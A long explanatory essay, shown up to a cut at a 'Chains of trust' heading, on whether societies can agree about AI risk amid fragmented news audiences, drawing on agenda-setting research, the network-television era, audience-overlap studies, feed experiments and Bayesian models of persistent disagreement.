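# Can societies agree about AI risk without a shared media environment?

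## What kind of agreement, and what has been lost

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers misuse by people, such as criminals using AI to write malware, as well as loss of human control over AI systems and damage to jobs and institutions. Governments try to limit these harms with rules on how companies build, test and release AI systems, and in a democracy those rules depend partly on what the public believes. Most people know about the dangers of AI only through news and other media. In the 1960s, most Americans who had a television on in the early evening were watching one of three newscasts. Audiences are now spread over far more sources, which raises the question of whether a society can still recognize a common danger and act on it.

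Wide agreement may matter more for AI than for most technologies. Safety rules cost money and delay products, and a government that imposes them to prevent a harm that has not happened yet needs voters to tolerate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so an early rule may prove useless or harmful and a late one may leave society exposed. Rivalry adds to the difficulty, because a company or country that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors. Countries could promise to slow down together, but they have little reason to trust a promise that half the electorate of the country making it wants to break.

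In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that a society loses the capacity to coordinate against more advanced AI risks when its public consensus and regulatory enforcement erode. This is a position paper, and it does not measure the effect. Governments make plenty of technical rules that few voters hear of, so not every AI rule can require mass agreement. Mass agreement probably matters most for rules that are expensive, contested and meant to last.

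### Concern, facts and policy

"Agreement about AI risk" can mean at least three things. People agree on concern when they think there is a problem, as when a truck driver and a retired colonel both tell a pollster that AI worries them. They agree on facts when they share an account of what the problem is, for example that criminals already use AI systems to run scams. They agree on policy when they want the same thing done, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission.

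A society can have any one of these without the others. The driver may fear for a job while the colonel fears a new biological weapon, so they share a worry and almost nothing else. Two officials can accept every page of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and still disagree about how to handle the evidence dilemma, because one fears a bad rule that nobody can later remove and the other fears delay. Even experts disagree on some questions. The report predicts that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but it finds economists divided over whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

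People who disagree about the facts can still agree on policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes international initiatives on "red lines", limits that developers should not let AI systems cross, covering unauthorized self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and actual incidents show criminal misuse more clearly than many of the others. But people who think self-replication is a remote prospect can support a ban because it would have almost no downside, while those who think it is imminent can support the same ban out of alarm.

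The media may matter more for some kinds of agreement than for others. Separate audiences can each grow worried about AI through different stories. Agreeing on the facts seems to require more, including someone both sides will believe when accounts conflict.

### What makes a media environment shared

A shared media environment is one in which most people see the same main news, from sources most of them trust. It has three parts. Overlapping exposure means many people see the same reports. A common agenda means they consider roughly the same issues important at a given time. Commonly trusted referees are people or institutions, such as a news anchor, a scientific academy or a statistics office, whose word most people accept in a dispute about facts. A society can have some of these parts without the others. For example, two audiences may watch the same video of an AI executive's testimony,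 each with its own commentator, and have no referee in common.

Research on common agendas goes back to a study of the 1968 American presidential election by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They compared the issues that news media stressed with those that uncommitted voters in one community thought most important, and the two rankings matched closely. They argued that readers learn how much weight to give an issue from how much space a story gets and where it appears. This effect, called agenda setting, concerns salience, the weight people give an issue compared with other issues. It does not determine which side of the issue they take.

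A match between two rankings does not show which one caused the other, since editors also follow their readers' interests. Ten years after the original paper, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* described a literature still divided over the direction of cause. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), two of whom had founded the field, reviewed scores of studies in *Agenda-Setting Research* and called the evidence mixed but on the whole supportive, especially for issues that most people do not encounter in daily life, such as foreign policy. They singled out German studies, which tracked coverage and opinion over months, as some of the strongest evidence. In Pamplona, Spain, in 1995, the public's ranking of six local issues correlated with the media's ranking at 0.73 for one newspaper, 0.63 for another and 0.56 for local television news.

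A randomized experiment provides stronger evidence about cause. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) arranged for 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on selected policy areas at randomly chosen times. Twitter posts about each policy area rose by about 63 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week, and the effect was similar across population groups. This suggests that a common agenda can partly survive without a common broadcast, even in a crowded media market, at least among people who post about politics.

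A common agenda can also diverge from the facts. Weaver and colleagues recount a study of Texas between 1992 and 1994, when the share of residents who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third, even though crime rates were falling. Public concern followed newspaper coverage, most closely the stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person.

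### Fragmentation and polarization

Audience fragmentation means that an audience spreads over many sources that have few users in common. Polarization means that political groups move apart in their opinions or in their feelings about each other. Either can happen without the other, though people often speak of them as one process.

Suppose two towns are deciding whether to let an AI system grade school exams. In Northfield, parents follow dozens of newsletters, channels and podcasts, and hardly any two households follow the same ones. Nearly all the parents still hear about the plan and dislike it, so the town is fragmented but not polarized. In Southfield, everyone reads the one local paper. After reading its report, supporters of one party conclude that machine grading is fairer, while supporters of the other conclude that it is inhuman, and the two camps eventually stop speaking. Southfield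 is polarized even though its residents share a news source, and a second local paper would not obviously make things better or worse.

The difference matters for remedies. Getting the same report in front of more people may help if the problem is fragmentation, but if the problem is polarization, it may just give the two camps something new to fight about.

### The network-television era

People who say that a shared media environment has disappeared are usually thinking of American television between the 1950s and the 1980s, when three commercial networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, were dominant. A handful of broadcasters also dominated television in most other countries until the mid-1980s, though many of those countries, unlike the United States, had a strong public broadcaster.

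Network television news did have a large audience. The political scientist Markus Prior reports in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* that the average American household in 1970 could receive about half a dozen channels, and that the three networks and their affiliates took 80 percent of all viewing. Of the people who had a television on in the early evening, three-quarters were watching network news. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews cites a higher figure for the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the sets in use at the dinner hour. Both news figures exclude households that were out or had the television off.

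Prior's explanation for these audiences is that many Americans in 1970 watched the news because little else was on, not because they cared more about public affairs. Prior builds on the economist Anthony Downs's idea that people can learn about politics as a by-product of looking for entertainment, as moviegoers did when they sat through a newsreel before the feature. This learning depends on the medium being inefficient, and it stops once viewers can find exactly the program they want when they want it. By 2005 the average viewer could choose among about 100 channels, and fewer than a fifth of households watched a network newscast on an average weeknight. That figure counts all households, so the fall from three-quarters was less steep than it looks. Some viewers had moved to cable and become heavy users of news, while many others had more or less given it up. On this account, a good part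 of the lost audience was people who had never much wanted the news, and a warning about AI would have to reach them too.

The networks also supplied a common agenda. Each wanted the broadest possible audience, and Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) notes that this discouraged unorthodox views. All three also relied heavily on politicians, military officers and credentialed experts. As a result, their programs were much alike. The networks also had the trust needed to settle disputes. The historian Chester Pach writes in *The US News Media and Vietnam* that polls in the 1960s showed Americans considered television the most believable news medium.

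### What the common news got wrong

The Vietnam War best shows the harm that trust could do. On August 4, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's administration reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days. No second attack had taken place. A historian at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, later confirmed this from the agency's own records, which it declassified in 2005 (National Security Archive, *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts*, 2005).

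The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* nevertheless reported the attack as fact on their front pages. *Remembering the Gulf of Tonkin and the Consequences of Wanting to Believe*, by the media-watchdog group FAIR, collects those headlines and the admiring editorials that followed. *Time* magazine printed a vivid account of a three-and-a-half-hour battle with ten torpedoes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf*, every detail was wrong except for some flares dropped by aircraft. The House of Representatives took 40 minutes to approve a resolution letting the president use force, and the Senate passed it 88 to 2. There was agreement on concern, facts and policy, but the supposed facts were false.

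Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out an advantage of traditional media, which is that when one outlet publishes something false, its competitors can correct it in public. But in August 1964 the competitors all relied on the same source. *Vietnam and the Press* traces this dependence to the government's control of information in wartime, deadlines that left little time for checking, and reporters' own loyalty as citizens. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, explains why relying on one source is so damaging. A majority is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is right more often than not and the judges make their mistakes independently. Newsrooms that repeat the same briefing also repeat its mistakes, so a dozen of them are hardly more reliable than one.

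The range of permitted opinion was narrow too. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" on behalf of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. Five years later Smith, by then an anchor at ABC, told a prime-time audience, "It is entirely good what we're doing in Vietnam." Pach, who quotes the line, notes that when anchors voiced personal views, they usually favored administration policy. In the early years of the Vietnam War, the media treated opposition to it as treasonous, the communication scholar Daniel Hallin said in Oxford Research Group's interview *The Media and War* (2018).

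There were exceptions. In August 1965 Morley Safer of CBS showed American marines burning the huts of a Vietnamese village, and in February 1968 Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor, told viewers that the war was a stalemate. Cronkite's broadcast is weaker evidence of what a trusted referee could do than people who miss the network era often claim. By August 1967 polls already showed that only a third of Americans supported Johnson's handling of the war, and Pach finds Cronkite's analysis strikingly close to what American officials were writing in private. The country also split bitterly over Vietnam while it watched the same three networks, much as Southfield did over its one newspaper.

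The era is therefore a poor ideal but still a useful comparison. People saw far more of the same media than they do now, and they probably had more trust in shared authorities on matters of fact. But official errors also reached tens of millions of people, with few rival sources to contradict them.

### From a warning to a rule

A warning about AI has to pass through several steps before it becomes a public rule. One such warning is that AI systems could help a novice make a biological weapon.

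1. **Exposure.** People hear the warning, from a newscast, a podcast, a friend or a chatbot.
2. **Belief.** They find it credible, which depends on who delivers it as well as on the evidence.
3. **Knowledge of others' beliefs.** They learn that other people are worried too, including people unlike themselves. A senator who privately takes the warning seriously may keep quiet for fear of standing alone.
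4. **Party positions.** Party leaders take the issue up, ignore it, or take opposite sides on it.
5. **Policy.** Legislators or regulators write a rule, for instance a duty to test new models for this ability before release, and somebody enforces it.

A shared media environment could help at every step, but in different ways. Overlapping exposure matters most at the first and third steps, and trusted referees matter most at the second. Once parties have taken opposite sides, it is much less clear that shared news can bring them back together.

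The order is also less fixed than it looks in a list. In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule the danger out, without waiting for a law or a mass movement. Influence can also run from the top down. Hallin found that the American media mostly followed opinion on Vietnam instead of leading it, including the opinion of policymakers, who had come to see the war as unwinnable.

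## How much news audiences still overlap

Whether different groups hear the same warning about AI depends on how much their news sources overlap. Audience sizes alone do not show this. If one news site reaches half of a country and another reaches a twentieth, the smaller site's readers may all use the larger site too, or none of them may. Researchers therefore measure how many people use both outlets in a pair, which they call audience duplication.

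### Measuring duplication

Two outlets would share some users even if people chose their news at random. Suppose a television channel reaches 40 percent of adults in a week and a newspaper reaches 30 percent. If watching the channel were unrelated to reading the paper, 30 percent of the channel's viewers would read it, or 12 percent of all adults (0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12). If 18 percent of adults in a survey use both, the overlap is greater than chance would produce. If only 6 percent do, the channel's viewers are half as likely to read the paper as the average adult.

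Researchers can repeat this test for every pair of outlets and map a country's news audience by drawing a line between two outlets whenever their audiences overlap more than expected by chance. The map's density is the share of possible lines that are drawn. It is 0 if no pair overlaps beyond chance and 1 if every pair does.

Fletcher and Nielsen (2017), in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, mapped the overlap between news audiences in six countries, using an online survey that YouGov ran in early 2016. Respondents ticked the outlets they had used in the past week. Fletcher and Nielsen kept the 14 most popular outlets in each country and linked two outlets only if their audiences overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. In Spain, about 85 of the 91 possible pairs were linked, a density of 0.93. The United States came next with 0.87, followed by France (0.80), Germany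 (0.73) and Denmark (0.56). The United Kingdom came last with 0.44, or about 40 pairs.

The researchers had predicted nearly the reverse, because they expected strong newspapers and well-funded public broadcasters to pull audiences together in Denmark and the United Kingdom. The size of those broadcasters probably explains the result. In both countries, about 78 percent of respondents used the main public broadcaster in a given week (the BBC in Britain, DR in Denmark), and many of them used no other news source. Fox News, the most widely used source in the United States, reached 37 percent.

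A low density can therefore describe a country with a strong common source. An outlet that everybody used could never overlap with another by more than chance. If a newspaper reached 30 percent of people, the two would share exactly 30 percent, which is also what chance predicts (1.00 × 0.30). Britain's 0.44 is less discouraging than it looks for someone trying to warn the public about AI, since a single BBC report could reach most of the country. *Nation Binding*, a 2016 study, also found a widely shared source in the Netherlands, where 75 percent of respondents watched the public broadcaster's news program at least once a week. Duplication is useful for detecting audiences that have sealed themselves off from each other, but the reach of the largest outlet is a better measure of whether a country has a common source.

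Fletcher and Nielsen also drew separate maps for online news and for print and broadcast news. The online map was denser in all six countries, by 0.06 in Spain and by 0.2 in Germany and the United Kingdom, though only the German difference was statistically significant. This counts against the common assumption that more choice must separate audiences. They suggest that free websites let keen readers use several outlets where they might once have bought one newspaper, and that platforms such as Facebook show news to people who were not looking for it. But a survey of the 14 biggest outlets could not have detected a small group that gets its news from obscure sites, and it relied on people's memory of what they had used.

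### Why American studies disagree

Studies that track behavior directly don't rely on people's memory, and most of them come from the United States. One team reports that Americans' online news diets are growing less fragmented, while another puts 17 percent of Americans in partisan news audiences. Both can be right because the teams counted different things.

Audiences for different news outlets overlapped more over time once mobile use was counted, according to *Exposure to news grows less fragmented with an increase in mobile access* (Yang, Majó-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020). The study used data from the measurement company Comscore on visits to 424 news outlets by a panel of about 250,000 people from October 2014 to December 2018. Overlap appeared to shrink in the desktop data alone, the only kind most earlier research had used, but it grew when phones and tablets were included. Outlets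 whose audiences were politically far apart shared fewer visitors, but political distance explained at most 16 percent of the variation in overlap, and less than 4 percent when the team kept only the strongest links between outlets.

Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) studied both television and web news in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. They used two panels run by the ratings company Nielsen from 2016 to 2019, one recording what about 85,000 Americans watched minute by minute and the other what about 60,000 browsed on desktop computers. They called people partisan-segregated if they spent at least half of their news time in a month on sources on one political side. On average, about 17 percent of Americans met this test through television and about 4 percent through the web.

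Much of the disagreement thus reflects a difference between television and the web. Cable viewers pick one of a few channels and tend to stay there, while even the most partisan web users in the study also visited some centrist sites. Television also matters more than the amount of research on online "echo chambers" suggests, because Americans in these years spent roughly five times as long on television news as on online news.

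The teams also differed over whether to count people or minutes. Suppose a woman spends ten hours a month on the right-wing site Breitbart and once follows a friend's link to CNN. Yang and colleagues would count her in the audience that the two sites share. Muise and colleagues would say she has a right-wing news diet, because she spends nearly all of her news time on one side. Counting people seems right for judging whether a dramatic warning could reach her at all, but counting minutes is better for guessing whose account of it she will hear over the following month.

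The 17 percent figure depends on what the study counted. It splits almost evenly between left and right if CNN counts as left-leaning, but if only MSNBC does, the left-leaning share drops from 8.7 to 3.6 percent. The study also left out local television news, so someone who watches Fox News and then an hour of local news every evening counts as a purely right-wing viewer. Only about a quarter of partisan news diets on television, and about one in twenty online, lasted six months. That suggests around 4 percent of the population stays in echo chambers long term.

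Yang and colleagues calculated chance overlap from all internet users, more than half of whom used no online news, and this can make news audiences look closer together than they are. In the earlier example, two outlets reach 40 and 30 percent of the population. If half the population ignores the news, those outlets reach 80 and 60 percent of the other half. If those people choose between outlets at random, 48 percent of them will use both. That is 24 percent of the whole population, twice the 12 percent expected by chance. The extra overlap comes entirely from some people liking news and others not. Overlap can rise among people who follow the news while the number of people who see no news also grows.

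### The same outlet, the same story

All of these measures compare audiences by outlet rather than by story. If two people visit the same newspaper's site, and one reads about an AI-assisted cyberattack while the other checks a football score, the data will record an overlap. The measures also miss overlap when people watch different channels that carry nearly the same news.

Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*, compared almost ten years of transcripts from ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, up to October 2022. They split the transcripts into 13.4 million short segments and classified them under 24 topics. ABC, CBS and NBC remained similar to one another in how much time they gave each topic. The cable channels moved away from the networks, and Fox News moved away from CNN and MSNBC. Some of the difference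 between cable and the networks is probably due to cable covering more politics, since the 24 topics filled 55 percent of cable segments and only 28 percent of network segments. That would not explain why Fox News and the other cable channels became less alike.

The study also compared how channels talked about the same topic. It measured the probability that a listener could identify the channel from a phrase of one or two words, where 0.50 means the listener is guessing. For cable against the networks, this probability was about 0.54, and it rose by about 0.016 over the period. Small differences per phrase accumulate as a listener hears more. In earlier research on speeches in the US Congress, which used the same measure, a rise from 0.52 to 0.54 per phrase meant that a listener's confidence about the speaker's party after one minute rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Straight news reports on cable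 contributed more to the divergence from the networks than opinion shows did.

Technology, like education and drugs, got a larger share of airtime on the networks than on cable, perhaps because it had no obvious party label. In early 2020, when every channel was reporting the start of the pandemic, the differences in their language shrank for a while before growing again later that year. A sudden AI disaster might have a similar effect, but a slow argument about how to regulate AI probably would not. The data end before AI became a major political story.

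The network television news that audiences share is losing viewers. In 2016 about 35 percent of American adults got their television news mainly from the three networks, and by 2023 about 25 percent did. The share who relied mainly on cable stayed near 15 percent, so most of the viewers the networks lost did not switch to partisan cable channels.

### Sorting or leaving

Many television viewers seem to have stopped watching news. *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, reports that the share of viewers who saw less than 30 minutes of news a month, or about one minute a day, rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 53 percent in 2022. Some of the rise may be temporary, because 2016 was a presidential election year, when interest in news runs high. These people may also get news in forms that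 the panel did not record. The researchers call this an unresolved puzzle.

Surveys from other countries show a similar trend. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. In the 46 markets with comparable data, the share who call themselves very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent. This comparison also overstates the decline, because people were following the pandemic in 2021. Casual users, who typically look at news once a week and have little interest in it, rose from 16 to 25 percent of respondents. The share who say they sometimes or often avoid the news is now 42 percent, up from 29 percent in 2017. That figure is easy to over-read, because it may well include people who follow politics closely but switch off on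 bad days.

Having more outlets does not seem to bring uninterested people back to the news. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news?*, followed about 55,000 Americans across television, the web and YouTube between 2016 and 2019. About 80 percent saw at least some television news, but fewer than half visited a news site. Only about 10 percent got news on all three, and these people were older, better educated and more often male than the rest. The data showed no trade-off between platforms, and heavy users of news on one tended to be heavy users on the others. The web data covered only desktop computers and so missed some casual reading on phones, but the gap between heavy and light news users would have to be much smaller on phones to change this conclusion.

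At least in the United States, leaving the news clearly affects more people than partisan sorting does. People who watch little or no television news outnumber partisan audiences by a wide margin, and outnumber long-term partisans many times over. A campaign to warn the public about AI-designed weapons would lose far more people because they are indifferent to the news than because they watch a hostile channel.

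The answer is less clear when measured by influence. In Muise and colleagues' study, the groups with the most partisan television diets made up 21 percent of the population but accounted for 64 percent of the minutes Americans spent on national television news. Those who watched mostly MSNBC averaged nearly two hours a day, against 21 minutes in one of the centrist groups. The team roughly estimates that partisan-segregated television viewers cast about 16 percent of the votes in the 2020 presidential election. Politicians who want to know what the public thinks about AI are likely to hear from these people first. So the loss of news audiences probably does more damage when a warning about AI first has to reach the public, and partisan sorting does more once parties start to take positions on it.

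### Where people get news in 2026

The Reuters Institute's survey also shows how news audiences have shifted since most of the tracking data ended. Averaged across the 48 markets, 54 percent of people now get news from social media and video networks, 52 percent from television, and 51 percent from news organizations' own sites and apps. This is the first year that social and video networks have led. The share of people using them for news has been roughly flat since 2020, while television and news sites have each lost 12 or 13 percentage points. Over the same period, the share who get news only from social and video networks has doubled from 6 to 12 percent. AI chatbots are still a minor source, with 10 percent of people using them for news each week.

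The averages don't show the large differences between countries. News sites and apps still lead social and video networks in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and several European countries. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands are the only countries where at least as many people watch television news as watch news video online.

Overlap is harder to interpret on social media. Facebook is the largest single platform for news, used by 43 percent, but two people who both get news there may never see the same item. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users say they come across news while they are there for other reasons. Prior described a similar accidental audience for network television, but in 1970 the people who had sat down for entertainment all got much the same bulletin.

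Trust has also fallen. Only 37 percent of respondents say they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the survey began asking in 2015. In the United States it is 25 percent, and 15 percent among Americans on the political right. Part of the global fall comes from people getting more of their news on social media, where they trust it much less (22 percent). Trust in the best-known news brands has fallen less, so the audience of a respected national broadcaster may still take its warnings seriously, even in a country where most people say they distrust "the news".

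### What feeds do to opinions

The best evidence on how people are affected by what they see comes from experiments in which researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and left other users' feeds unchanged. Knowing only what people see does not reveal these effects.

During the 2020 American election, researchers ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One changed how much people saw from sources on their own political side, and another replaced the ranking algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed. Neither had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to the summary in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). This weakens the case for trying to reduce polarization simply by mixing people's news sources.

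Piccardi and colleagues suspected that the content of posts mattered more than who had published them. In summer 2024 they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile, and before the intervention they made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week pushing these posts down for some participants and inserting extra ones for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

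At the end of the experiment, people who had seen less hostile content rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers, who published the experiment in *Science* in 2025, compare changes of this size with about three years of the long-term growth in partisan dislike. Anger and sadness also changed by roughly four or five points on a similar scale, but only while people were using the feed. The reordering had no significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they liked and shared posts, so a platform might be able to do the same without losing much engagement.

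The effect on warmth is small, and its plausible range for the first group runs from near zero (0.15) to about 4 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so how long the change lasted is unknown. The change was also in feelings about the other party, and people can like their opponents a little more without agreeing with them.

In a 2023 experiment on X, the feed algorithm did change some opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald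 Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not detectably change. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on opinions.

This asymmetry may explain the null results from 2020, when the researchers also switched an algorithm off. According to Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off. An algorithm may already have shaped whom people listen to by the time a researcher turns it off. X's algorithm also demoted posts by traditional media, the outlets most likely to give different users the same report.

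These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including politicians and journalists, carries on as before. They cannot show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed at once. The effect could be larger, because people would also hear from friends whose feeds had changed. Even so, the results fit the research on agenda setting fairly well. A few weeks of a different feed can change which problems people consider urgent, and that is probably the effect that matters most for an issue like AI risk, which competes with inflation and crime for attention.

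## Why the same warning convinces some groups and not others

People who see a warning about AI in their feeds still have to decide whether to believe it, and that depends a lot on how much they trust its source. People with different levels of trust can draw opposite conclusions from the same warning, even if they all reason well.

### Three groups and one warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule has one step:

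odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a warning, it measures trust in the warning. A smoke alarm has a high ratio if it sounds in most fires and rarely otherwise, but a ratio close to 1 if it sounds every morning whether or not there is a fire.

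Suppose an AI company warns that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Three groups hear the warning, and each starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is serious.

Group A thinks the company would give this warning 80 percent of the time if the risk were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the warning raises the group's odds that the risk is real from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50 percent. Two more independent warnings with the same ratio raise the odds to 4 and then to 16, or about 94 percent.

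Group B thinks the company would warn equally often whether or not the risk is real, perhaps because warnings make good advertising. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so its estimate stays at 20 percent however many warnings it hears.

Group C thinks a warning is slightly more likely if the risk is not real (60 percent) than if it is (40 percent). Its members might reason that a company with a truly dangerous product would keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while one with a harmless product would boast about its power. Their likelihood ratio is two-thirds, so each warning makes them less worried. After three warnings, they think the chance that the risk is real is about 7 percent.

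The groups began in full agreement, heard the same three warnings and applied the same rule, but ended up 87 points apart. A single silence from the company instead of a warning would have had the opposite effect, lowering Group A to about 6 percent and raising Group C to 27.

The same warning could also come from a source that all three groups trust as much as Group A trusts the company, such as a national academy of sciences.

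| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one company warning | 50% | 20% | 14% |
| After three company warnings | 94% | 20% | 7% |
| After one further warning from the academy | 98% | 50% | 23% |
| After three further warnings from the academy | 99.9% | 94% | 83% |

The academy multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so Group A's odds remain 216 times Group C's and the earlier disagreement persists. The groups agree in practice because all three eventually become confident enough to want something done.

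These calculations assume that each warning is independent evidence. If all three company warnings repeat one press release, Group A should stop at 50 percent. The percentages are invented, but pollsters have measured this kind of trust, including trust in health authorities during COVID-19 and in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why more evidence may not settle it

Even unlimited evidence may not bring the groups to agreement. In a classic result, two people who see the same endless stream of informative evidence end up agreeing, however different their starting points, as long as neither rules out the truth at the start and both know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even a tiny doubt about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave people disagreeing permanently.

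In their main example, with numbers filled in, two people follow the same long series of safety tests on AI systems, each of which comes back "dangerous" or "safe". One expects the tests to be right about 75 percent of the time, and the other expects about 85 percent. Both allow a very small chance that the tests are uninformative. After thousands of tests, 75 percent of the results are "dangerous". The first person expected this if AI were dangerous, and becomes almost certain that it is. The second expected about 85 percent "dangerous" results if AI were dangerous and 15 percent if it were safe. Since 75 percent fits neither, this person decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to their original belief.

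If one of them started at one-third and the other at two-thirds, their final beliefs will be at least a third apart whatever the tests show. They agree on every test result and make the same predictions about future tests. Before the series starts, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that some arbitrarily small doubt of this kind can prevent agreement in any model of the classic type, though not every small doubt does. In their standard case, agreement survives if people consider surprising test results extremely unlikely, as they would under a bell curve, and fails if they consider such results a bit more likely. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they diverge. The proof assumes perfect reasoners who see all the same evidence and never completely rule out any pattern of results, so it shows that disagreement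 is possible but does not predict how often real people will disagree.

The paper also gives a more everyday reason why more evidence can backfire. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons program, but if they find it everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments. Warnings about AI could lose credibility in the same way if every new model came with one.

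What happened to Groups A and C is consistent with another theorem, which Danenberg (2025) describes in *Bayesian Polarization*. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that a public signal cannot push two Bayesian reasoners in opposite directions on a single question if both agree on how likely the signal is under each possible answer. Groups A and C disagree about those likelihoods, so the theorem does not apply to them.

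Danenberg shows that even people who agree on this can move further apart in their views when two questions are involved. In Danenberg's example, one voter is 62.5 percent confident that the liberal policy is best on the economy and equally confident about immigration, while another is 37.5 percent confident on both. They then learn that the same side is right on both questions, but not which side. The first voter's confidence rises to 75 percent on each question, and the second's falls to 25 percent. Something similar might happen if people came to see concern about AI as part of one party's package of views.

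In a 2025 Pew survey of Americans that Danenberg cites, 67 percent said partisan disagreement over basic facts comes mainly from different interpretations of the same information. This is only their opinion about the cause, but it is consistent with studies of online news, which find a modest amount of partisan sorting.

### When disagreement breeds distrust

The three groups differed in trust from the start. O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) showed how distrust can also grow out of disagreement among honest people who share all their data. They had in mind cases such as chronic Lyme disease, where doctors who want to help the same patients and read the same articles have split into two camps that dismiss each other's evidence.

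They simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists choosing between two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. In each round, those who favor the new treatment try it and report their results to everyone, and all the scientists update their beliefs. When they trusted each other fully, every simulation ended in consensus, usually on the better treatment.

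O'Connor and Weatherall then made the scientists in their model doubt a colleague's results more the further apart their beliefs were. Past a certain distance, a report had no effect. The scientists updated their beliefs using a formula called Jeffrey's rule, which averages the belief that would be right if the reported result were genuine and the belief that would be right if it were not, weighted by the scientist's confidence in the report.

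In one of their examples, two scientists start with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.3 that the new treatment is better. A good result for the treatment raises these to 0.88 and 0.45. Both scientists move closer to the truth, but the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.43, so the skeptic will discount the next result more heavily. Across all the settings they tried, half of the simulations ended in stable polarization, 40 percent in agreement on the better treatment and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend heavily on the settings, and a simulation counts as polarized even if only one scientist disagrees with the rest, so the shares can't be used to estimate how often real communities split.

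The scientists always reached consensus eventually as long as they gave even their most distant colleagues a little weight, although it took two or three times as long as with full trust. Permanent camps formed only when some scientists stopped listening to others altogether.

In another version, scientists who strongly disagreed with a colleague took the colleague's results as evidence for the opposite, much as Group C did. Both camps then became nearly certain of their views, and more scientists usually ended up wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to a 2016 study by Cook and Lewandowsky in which conservatives became more skeptical about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. A single study is weak evidence for such an odd reaction, and Group B's indifference may well be the more common problem.

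Everyone in these simulations is honest, which makes distrust look worse than it is. In 1954 the American tobacco industry set up a research committee that selectively publicized misleading results, and people who ignored it were better off. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others, rather than sources one disagrees with. For Lyme disease, they propose having a neutral group review the evidence, since doctors in each camp might listen to someone whose views are closer to their own than the other camp's are.

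The model also leaves out every reason for trust except agreement on the question at hand. Real people may trust a doctor, a brother or a fellow veteran who disagrees with them about AI.

### Chains of trust

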